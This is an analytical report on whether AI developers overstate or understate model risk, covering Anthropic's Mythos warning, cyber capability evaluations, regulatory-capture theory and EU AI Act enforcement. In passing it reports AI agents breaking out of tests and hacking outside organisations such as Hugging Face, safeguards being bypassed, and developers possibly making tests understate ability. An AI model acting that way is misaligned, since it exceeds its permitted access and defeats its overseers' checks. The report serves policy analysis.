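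Critics called this marketing within days. *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision’* (Small, 2026) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which usually means bending regulation in one's own favor. Sacks had already made this accusation in October 2025, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, so his view of the company didn't depend on what Mythos could do.

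Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell people a shelter for $100 million. The comparison is a little unfair, because the $100 million in the announcement was the value of the free usage Anthropic was offering.

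Altman also said that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases. But about two weeks later, it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A source told Axios that the model was roughly as capable as Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). OpenAI evidently agreed that models with these skills needed some restrictions, though a company can believe this and still think a competitor has exaggerated.

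Anthropic seems not to have replied directly to the marketing charge. Its nearest answer is *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026), which says that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. The model had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws, but rated only 62.4% as high or critical. In more than a third of the cases examined, then, the model's severity rating was too high or the flaw wasn't real. At that rate, Anthropic still expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 to be high or critical.

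Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public 18 days after that update. Its safeguards pass risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus saw the release as proof of a routine he calls "scare, hype, release". He traces it back to GPT-2, which several of Anthropic's leaders had worked on at OpenAI.

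The release was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that wider access depended on better safeguards. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company had tested Fable 5 internally and with outside attackers, and had set the filters to block too much rather than too little (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Still, 18 days is a short time to go from having no adequate safeguards to having them. Anthropic may have been close to finishing them in May, or it may have lowered its standard. Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards within days, which somewhat supports Marcus's case, although Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws.

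### Was the warning true?

Anthropic claimed a leap in two skills an attacker needs, finding software flaws and developing exploits (ways to use those flaws to break in). In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI looked at the public evidence for each and reached a different conclusion about each.

To measure skill at exploits, Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equal. Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 but weaker than the version Anthropic's partners received.

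The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were searching much harder, partly with Anthropic's free credits. If they had spent as much on an older model, they might have found many of the same flaws.

The software library curl is the best-known counterexample. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools to search its code, which is among the most heavily checked in the world. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than earlier tools. According to Anthropic's update, however, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version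 with Claude Opus 4.6. Neither case controls for effort, and curl may have had few flaws left to find.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended company.

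Later tests gave mixed evidence. GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos*, from gentic.news, treats this as a tie, and the difference is indeed too small to separate the models with so few attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in six of ten and also got through a simulated industrial control system that had stopped every earlier model.

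Anthropic's factual claims about exploits therefore hold up fairly well, while its claims about finding flaws are uncertain. Whether the model was too dangerous to release also depends on how quickly attackers would use it and how quickly companies would repair their software. Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought the alarmed response had gone beyond the evidence. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), other practitioners add that they already had more flaws than they could fix. That backlog could make a better flaw-finder less useful to defenders without making it less dangerous. Epoch AI concluded that if these abilities became widely available, companies would probably have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

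### Independent tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra for hacking ability has stronger support. The 2025 version of the company's framework reserves this rating for models that can, without human help, exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or carry out new kinds of attack on them.

The testing company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category.

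On 1 December, the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its designers had secured, leaving no deliberate way in (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026) and needed just over five hours (Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). The institute concluded that the results support the Critical rating for both models.

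OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical and Astra at Critical, and the institute's test separated the models at the same point. If OpenAI had been inflating its ratings for prestige, one might expect it to have rated Sol too high as well. But the test used a single network that no one was defending, whereas OpenAI's definition refers to many systems. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended.

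The institute tested the models with their safeguards switched off, so its results show what the models can do, not how dangerous they are in public use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in the company's own tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, the released version of Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for Sol. Customers may not realise that the "Critical" rating describes the model before these protections are applied.

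### Did Anthropic profit from the warning?

The Mythos warning almost certainly brought Anthropic attention. According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, the alarmed response increased both the perceived threat and the company's stature. Governments met with banks to discuss the model, and parts of the US government asked for access while the Pentagon was treating the company as a supply chain risk. Fable 5 went on sale at double the price of Anthropic's Opus models. Marcus says Anthropic's valuation leapt after the announcement but gives no figure.

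It is harder to say how much of this came from the warning. Anthropic's model beat its competitors in many tests, and investors would probably have paid for that even if the company had released it without a warning. A better model that costs more to run would also normally have a high price. To isolate the warning's effect, one would need an equally good model from a similar company that gave no warning. GPT-5.5 comes closest, but OpenAI differs from Anthropic in too many other ways.

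Anthropic also gave up revenue. Suppose that holding the model back cost it $2 million a day in sales for the 63 days until Fable 5 came out. That would be $126 million, or at most $226 million with the free credits. If investors valued the company at $300 billion, a rise of only 0.1% would be worth more than that to shareholders, and no analyst could detect so small a change in a private company's value. These figures are invented, but they show how a warning could pay for itself without anyone being able to measure the gain. The lost sales may also have been smaller, because the model needed so much computing power that Anthropic might have struggled to serve everyone.

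The export controls in June also hurt Anthropic, although it is unclear whether its warning caused them. While Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Epoch AI considers CyberGym scores close to the maximum possible, so the 1.8-point gap means little. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found no explanation for why the two companies were treated differently. Officials acted because of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and they soon asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 too, which weakens the case that Anthropic was punished for its warning. Around 20 organisations got GPT-5.6 at first, while roughly 100 companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

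### Did profit motivate it?

Even if the warning was both true and profitable, Anthropic could have given it because it sincerely feared its model, because it wanted publicity, or for both reasons. A company with either motive would try to get governments and software makers to pay attention.

Suppose an observer thinks that concern and publicity are equally likely motives, and that a company with a dangerous model would announce the danger 90% of the time if it were concerned and 95% of the time if it wanted publicity. After a true warning, the observer should raise the chance of a publicity motive only from 50% to 51%. A false warning would raise it to 92% if a publicity-seeking company would exaggerate about a harmless model 60% of the time and a concerned one would do so by mistake 5% of the time. Showing that Anthropic's warning about Mythos was false would therefore have damaged the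 company a good deal, but showing that the model was dangerous does little to prove the company sincere.

Profiting from an announcement also doesn't show whether a developer was sincere, because newspapers and investors react to the announcement and can't see the motive. Many honest acts benefit whoever does them. For example, a drug company that recalls a contaminated product may gain its customers' trust, but that doesn't show it recalled the product for publicity.

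The technology newsletter Stratechery suggests that the two motives may not be separable. Its article *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that Anthropic really believes its warnings, but that its safety policies keep turning out to be good for business, which the article calls "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". For example, when Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, even for business customers it had promised no retention. It said it needed the data to catch misuse and would not train on it, but such data would also be valuable for training. It also planned to secretly make the model worse at helping people build competing models, citing the danger of speeding up AI development, and then dropped the secrecy.

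These examples make self-interest more plausible, but they have the same weakness as the Mythos case, since safety and business motives would both lead to the same policy. Decisions where the two motives conflict would be more useful evidence. Anthropic's resistance to the export controls does not clearly separate them, because a sincere company could have made the same argument. Anthropic did play down a risk when the restriction was no longer one it had chosen, but it was disputing the importance of one way around its safeguards, not what Mythos could do without them.

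Public warnings can also have legal motives. Duball notes that in September, Anthropic warned in its prospectus for selling shares to the public that its models' growing autonomy could increase the potential for harm. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, so a company has good reason to include such a warning even if it thinks the risk is unlikely and doesn't hope to impress anyone.

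Internal documents would be better evidence of motive than any public statement. The only recent example points towards a developer understating risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. According to Duball, the New York Times later reported that the company had ignored its staff's security concerns months earlier, and that executives had pressed for faster testing in emails the newspaper had seen. Nobody seems to have published comparable emails about the decision to announce Mythos.

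## Do higher tiers keep competitors out?

Strict rules can keep competitors out of a market. When American regulators moved some medical devices into a lower risk class, many more companies began to make them. But a company can't keep rivals out by overstating the risk of its own system, because its placement in a higher tier puts no duties on anyone else. The company would have to get its rivals' products into that tier too, and critics accuse at least one AI developer of trying to do this.

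### How a company can profit from a rule that costs it money

The argument that a large company might welcome a strict tier has three premises:

1. Many of the tier's duties cost about the same however many customers a company has.
2. A large, established company can bear these costs more easily than a small one.
3. Its rivals have to bear them too.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) sets out the general theory. A dominant firm that cuts prices to drive out rivals loses money in the meantime, usually faster than they do. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if none of them leaves the market, because rivals with higher costs sell less and the market price goes up. One of its examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

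Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, applied the theory to government rules. A rule increases a company's profit if it raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own average cost. In a competitive market where all suppliers respond equally to price, the price increase is

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + e_D / e_S)

ΔMC is the increase in the cost of serving one more customer, averaged across suppliers and weighted by market share. The elasticities e_D and e_S measure how strongly demand and supply respond to price. If they are equal, the price rises by half the average cost increase.

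Suppose the largest seller of hiring software has 60% of the market and pays 100 euros per customer to meet the high-risk duties. Its smaller rivals share the other 40% and pay 1,000 euros per customer. The average cost increase is 460 euros, so the price rises by half that, or 230 euros. The largest seller gains 130 euros per customer, and its rivals lose 770.

If only the largest seller files as high-risk, the average cost increase is only 60 euros and the price rises by 30, so the seller loses 70 euros per customer. In the payoff model, B included any gain to a firm from the duties raising its rivals' costs, but that part of B is close to zero for a company that enters the tier alone.

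A company that wants protection from competitors therefore has a reason to widen the tier as well as join it. For example, a company whose ranking tool is truly high-risk could tell the European Commission that searchable CV databases are just as dangerous and belong in the same tier. That might well overstate the risk of other companies' products, but an authority that checked the company's own filing would find nothing wrong with it.

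Fixed costs complicate the example because they don't change the cost of serving one more customer. Writing a risk management procedure, for instance, costs about the same for ten customers as for 10,000. Such costs raise the price only if some rivals leave or never enter. Salop and colleagues allow for this, because a potential entrant has to consider its average cost. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, examine how high fixed costs must be for the strategy to be profitable. Suppose each small supplier earns 150,000 euros a year. A duty that costs every company 200,000 a year would drive them all out, but at 100,000 they would all stay, and the largest seller would bear the cost without losing a competitor.

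### Medical devices that moved down a class

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, generally only have to register. Makers of Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, usually have to show that the device is equivalent to one already on sale. Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves, generally need "premarket approval" based on clinical evidence. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the average cost of dealing with the FDA was $24 million for Class II and $75 million for Class III.

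Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, used FDA reclassifications to measure how these requirements affect a market. The FDA moved 12 types of device from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and dozens of others from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared them with three groups of devices that were still in their original class: those with similar records of innovation, those that treat similar conditions, and those that the FDA reclassified later. Before the change, the reclassified devices had followed much the same trends as the others, and companies found the timing hard to predict, so the differences that appeared afterwards were probably caused by the change in class.

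| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Entry by new companies | Up 600% (FDA submissions) | Up 72% (patent filings) |
| Patents filed | Up about 140% | Up about 60%, but could be chance |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No consistent change | Down |

The 600% increase was from a low base, as a typical Class III device type attracted a new company about once every 14 years before the move and once every two years after it. Companies that already sold other devices entered more often than new ones did, so Class III had been keeping out established manufacturers as well. Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution, who discussed an earlier draft of the study, estimated that new entrants accounted for roughly 30% of the additional devices.

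After a move to Class II, companies with the least FDA experience submitted about 850% more devices, and those with the most submitted about 50% more. This supports the premise that established companies bear regulatory duties more easily.

The evidence on prices is weaker. If Class III had let manufacturers charge more, prices should have fallen after the move to Class II, but they barely changed. But Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to medical procedures, so the study could have missed a real effect. Prices did fall after moves to Class I. Rogers reports a drop of 32%, although an estimate of 0.32 on a logarithmic scale corresponds to about 27%. When medical coders, rather than a language model, matched devices to procedures, the drop was about 13%.

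Rogers studied only moves to a lower class, and the FDA chose devices it considered safe enough to move, so the results may not apply when a regulator raises a tier. The costs are also on a different scale from those of the EU's AI Act, for which 400,000 euros is a high estimate.

### Contact lens makers who wanted the higher class

Some makers of soft contact lenses for daily wear, one of the 12 device types, had opposed the move. *The Role of Federal Policy*, a chapter of a 1984 case study for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the dispute. Hard lenses were in Class II, and more than 50 companies made them. Soft lenses were in Class III, and few small companies managed the required clinical trials, which cost $250,000 to $350,000 even for those that bought their plastic from a supplier.

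In the early 1980s the FDA was considering a lower regulatory class for soft lenses, but it did not announce the change until 1994. The chapter attributes the delay mainly to the complexity of the law, and to a lesser extent to opposition from companies that already had approval. Larger manufacturers owned almost all the clinical data, so each newcomer had to gather its own. According to the chapter, this gave approved companies a "vested interest" in keeping the barrier high.

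This is probably the closest historical parallel to a company seeking a higher tier to keep out competitors. The manufacturers had already paid for approval and wanted others to pay too. They didn't need to exaggerate the danger of their own lenses, and nothing in the chapter suggests that they did.

Class III didn't eliminate competition. Bausch & Lomb's share of soft lens sales fell from 61% in 1978 to a little over 40% in 1982, according to *Producers of Contact Lenses*, another chapter of the case study. The wholesale price of a soft lens fell from $68.70 in 1975 to $30 in 1982. But most of the successful challengers belonged to larger corporations, such as Revlon and Johnson & Johnson, so Class III seems to have affected which companies could compete more than whether any did.

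### Protection from lawsuits

Class III can also protect manufacturers from some lawsuits, whether or not it keeps competitors out. In 1996 a doctor inflated a balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's coronary artery above its rated pressure, and it burst. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, under New York law for negligence and for selling a defective product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that they could not bring those claims because the catheter was a Class III device with premarket approval.

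Federal law forbids states to add their own safety requirements to the federal ones for a medical device. Before granting premarket approval, the FDA reviews the device's safety, and it then requires the company to make the device almost exactly as approved. A jury that found the design unsafe would in effect be imposing a different requirement, so approval protects the company from such a verdict. The usual Class II review doesn't give the same protection, because the FDA mainly checks that a device is equivalent to an older one, which may never have had a safety review.

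The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that patients can sue despite this protection if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules, and that lower courts disagree about which claims qualify.

For most devices, the liability protection probably wouldn't justify the cost of a higher class. Rogers cites an estimate that product liability can cost manufacturers up to 3.8% of revenue. On a device with $200 million in annual sales, complete protection would save at most $7.6 million a year. In the survey, Class III costs an average of $51 million more than Class II, so the company would need nearly seven years to recover the difference. A manufacturer with $2 billion in annual sales could recover it in eight months.

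Protection from lawsuits may also make products less safe. Some Class II devices had similar protection in the 1990s and lost it when they moved to Class I. Serious injuries then fell, and they fell more for devices made by large companies, which have more to lose in court. Rogers found no such improvement among a group of devices that moved in 2015, after their protection had already ended.

The AI Act doesn't give providers of high-risk systems this kind of immunity. If a future AI law did, a company could gain from entering the higher tier even if its rivals didn't. That would be a better reason to overstate its own system's risk than trying to exclude rivals.

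### What compliance costs AI companies

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, is a closer comparison for software than medical devices are. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, which increased market concentration by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of the year, although the law's effect lasted among advertising suppliers. Small suppliers lost business because websites dropped them, whether or not they could afford to comply.

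The cost of the AI Act's high-risk duties has been disputed since 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* describes a disagreement between the European Commission and Ben Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Mueller's estimate included the cost of setting up a quality management system (the procedures a company uses to control how it designs and tests its products), which can be hundreds of thousands of euros. The Commission's staff left this cost out, saying it would be "misleading" to include it because most companies making AI already had such a system.

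Both sides could be right about different companies. If a quality management system costs 300,000 euros, a medical device manufacturer that already has one pays nothing extra, while a start-up pays the full amount before it sells anything. The Commission's approach may better estimate the cost to a typical company, but the effect on competition depends on the difference in cost between established manufacturers and start-ups, which an average doesn't show.

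Mueller also said that the debate depended on how many systems would count as high-risk. In appliedAI's sample, the highest possible share was about three times the lowest, so estimates of the total cost could differ by the same factor for that reason alone. The Act has changed a lot since 2021, so figures from that year are now a poor guide.

Legislators can also reduce the burden on small companies directly. The AI Act lets small companies use simplified technical documentation and sets lower maximum fines for them, but it doesn't take their systems out of the high-risk tier. California and New York go further by exempting start-ups with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the heavier frontier duties, so a larger developer can't use those duties to push them out of the market.

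A revenue floor does less to protect companies just above it. Suppose the heavier duties cost $5 million a year. A developer with $510 million in revenue would pay about 1% of its revenue, while Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, would pay less than 0.01%. But a single training run large enough to count under these laws costs far more than $5 million, so the duties are unlikely to determine whether a company enters the market.

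### The framework that few companies have seen

The American framework for covered frontier models has prompted a different complaint, about access to the rules. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies not invited to the August briefings didn't know what the framework contained. On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, asked President Trump to publish it. Gold (2026) first reported their letter in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

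Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to keep parts of the framework confidential. But it warns that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies may "enable regulatory capture" and entrench their models. This is a prediction, and the letter gives no example of a company that has already lost business.

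It is also unclear how exclusive the briefings were. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that "a variety of smaller companies" attended, along with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan, citing Semafor, reports that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Both reports could be true if a few small companies attended and most did not.

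This complaint doesn't fit the theory of raising rivals' costs well. Developers of open models escape the review, which Nolan notes could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Secrecy is more likely to harm a small company with a closed model near the frontier. OpenAI can plan its launch around the review and prepare the secure environment, while a start-up that hasn't read the framework can do neither. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a related worry that companies without a briefing won't volunteer their models, because they don't know enough about the process.

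The capture theory would fit better if the government extended the framework to open models, because rivals that now escape the review would then face it. The Daily Signal reported in August that the administration was considering this, but Axios reported that the version shown to companies that month explicitly left open models unrestricted after release. Proof that closed-model developers had lobbied for the extension would be much better evidence of capture than the secrecy is.

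### Is Anthropic seeking regulatory capture?

David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture before and after its Mythos warning. He repeated the charge in August 2026, when he was no longer President Trump's AI adviser. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) summarises his claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade the government to adopt strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Sacks compared the result to the DMV, the American motor vehicle office known for its queues, and predicted that models would have to wait in line for approval.

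Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set level, or apply only to the most advanced models. Amodei also said that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because powerful models need so much computing.

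Amodei's reply is fairly strong in the case of start-ups, because a company can't raise its rivals' costs with a rule that exempts them. It is weaker for rivals that are big enough to be covered but much smaller than Anthropic. It also doesn't settle whether regulation would hold back open models. Amodei favours rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks. Such rules could be hard on the developers of these models, who can't monitor or withdraw a model once others have downloaded it. But open models might be more dangerous for the same reason, so support for such rules could be sincere.

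Kahn thinks Sacks presents a false choice between regulation and competition. Large restaurant chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety rules than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. So rules and competition can coexist, but restaurants are cheap to open, while few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Losing even one or two AI competitors would therefore matter more.

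Most large developers have not supported strict tiers, which suggests that they don't generally expect such tiers to protect them. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made many of them, it wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic then endorsed SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025.

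OpenAI, Google and Meta could all have afforded to comply with SB 1047, so the ability to pay doesn't explain who supported it. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits the capture theory somewhat better, because the company had already published the kind of safety framework the law requires and would have had little extra to do. But OpenAI and Google had published frameworks too, and a company sincerely worried about its models would also have written one early and wanted others to do the same. Public positions are also an incomplete record, since a company can endorse a bill and still lobby privately to change it.

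Salop and colleagues faced the same difficulty in 1984. They found little decisive evidence that companies' pursuit of profit alone explained any regulation, and pointed out that a rule can protect consumers and enrich some producers at the same time. They suggested asking first whether a rule could plausibly raise rivals' costs enough to be profitable. If it couldn't, we can reject the profit explanation without knowing anyone's motives. By that test, SB 53's heavier duties are not a plausible way to exclude start-ups below its revenue floor, because the duties don't apply to them. It would be harder to reject the profit explanation for a rule that covered every developer of open models, whatever its size.

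## How can a regulator detect a false classification in either direction?

European regulators can order a provider to correct a system it has classified too low, but they can act only indirectly when it has classified a system too high. Most of the available detection methods, however, can expose both errors, and some are better at exposing exaggeration. Interpreting the results is harder, because most of the companies that a check flags may be honest if false claims are rare, and a wrong label doesn't prove that anyone lied.

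### Powers over high-risk systems

A national authority can re-examine an exempt system under Article 80 of the AI Act without waiting for a complaint. The current text, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, lets the authority run checks using the EU database, where providers register these systems. An inspector could pick the CV database from that list, ask for the company's written assessment and compare it with the product.

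If the tool turns out to be high-risk, the authority sets a deadline for meeting the high-risk duties. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine even if the original mistake was innocent.

The 2026 amendments added no equivalent for systems wrongly called high-risk, so an authority that suspects exaggeration has to use rules written for other purposes.

The fine for incorrect information is the most useful tool, and it applies to false classifications in either direction. The maximum is 7.5 million euros or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The fine covers only replies to requests, so an authority would have to ask the company whether its search function selects candidates and then show that the answer was false.

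For a small company with 20 million euros in turnover, the fine would be limited to 200,000 euros. In the payoff model, the well-prepared company with the CV database gained the same amount from over-claiming before any penalty, so the fine would cancel the gain only if the authority were certain to catch the company.

If a provider ignores an order to correct a wrongly used CE mark, an authority can also restrict or recall "the high-risk AI system", though it is unclear whether those words cover a system that was never high-risk.

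The European Commission's AI Office has somewhat broader powers over the systems it supervises itself. These include most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a hiring assistant that a large AI developer builds on its own model. The AI Office can inspect premises, recover its costs from a company that broke the rules, and fine breaches of "any applicable provision" of the Act. The power to fine might cover an exaggerated filing, but the AI Office would still have to name a provision that the filing broke.

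A provider that files as high-risk also makes itself easier to inspect. Authorities get full access to the documentation and training data of high-risk systems, and can demand source code if everything else has proved insufficient. An inspector checking whether a CV database meets the high-risk requirements might well notice that they never applied to it, but the Act does not specify what the inspector should do then.

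National authorities will have few occasions to use these powers before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, and many were slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, another article for Yicai.

### Powers over general-purpose models

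The Commission is better equipped to check general-purpose models. It can ask a provider for its documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The draft rules allowed the Commission to demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, according to the law firm CMS.

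A provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect information about a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The rule for high-risk systems applies only to information supplied in reply to a request, but this rule is not clearly limited in that way. A provider that inflated its compute figure to enter the systemic-risk tier might therefore be liable for the notification itself, although no court has tested that reading.

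The Commission began to use these powers three weeks after it got them, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He thinks they show that the AI Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the systemic-risk criteria. Providers in the systemic-risk tier received extra questions about the tier's duties.

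The European Commission asked dozens of companies for information, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The replies could show that a model is in the wrong tier, but the Commission seems to have asked mainly how developers meet their duties.

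The AI Office sent more pointed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of tests over the summer and hacked outside organisations. It did so after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

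Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The dispute is about how the companies managed risk, not which tier their models belong in. There seems to be no public record of the Commission evaluating a model under its new powers, fining a provider for incorrect information, or questioning a claim that a model is dangerous.

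The regulator may not have the staff to do much of this. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that small will probably spend its time on models that might be more dangerous than their developers admit.

### What each method can catch

The table gives examples of what an investigator might find with each of the main methods.

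| Method | Sign of understated risk | Sign of overstated risk |
|---|---|---|
| File audit | The manual for an "exempt" CV database explains how to rank applicants | The manual for a "high-risk" CV database describes only keyword search |
| Independent capability test | A model that its developer calls harmless breaks into a test network | A model that its developer calls dangerous fails at easy hacking tasks |
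| Compute records | The developer used far more chip time than its reported total needs | The developer used too little chip time to reach its reported total |
| Comparison of statements | Salespeople promise a shortlist that the filing leaves out | The filing describes a shortlist that no customer has ever received |
| Whistleblowers | An engineer reports that managers buried a worrying test | An engineer reports that the marketing team chose the tier |

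File audits are the cheapest method because the company has already written most of the documents, but their results depend on how thorough the auditor is. In New York, state auditors found at least 17 potential breaches of the hiring law among companies where city officials had found one. Even a complete and accurate file can leave the classification unsettled, for example when it is unclear whether a search function counts as producing a shortlist.

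Capability tests help only where the tier depends on what a model can do. A hiring tool's tier depends on how it is used, so no test score could show that the CV database is exempt.

Where capability does matter, how informative a low score is depends on which tier the developer wants. A developer can make test results understate its model's ability, so a low score is weak evidence of low capability if the developer would prefer the lower tier. A developer that wants the higher tier has an incentive to help its model do well. If it claims that a model is dangerous but fails to demonstrate this when given the chance, exaggeration is a likely explanation. By contrast, the British government's tests of Claude Mythos Preview gave some support to Anthropic's claims about hacking.

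Test scores can also be unstable. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after minor changes in wording. They propose that an authority first decide how often a system may fail and on what range of inputs. A tester would then run the system on many slightly altered inputs and calculate an upper limit on its true failure rate, without needing access to its internals.

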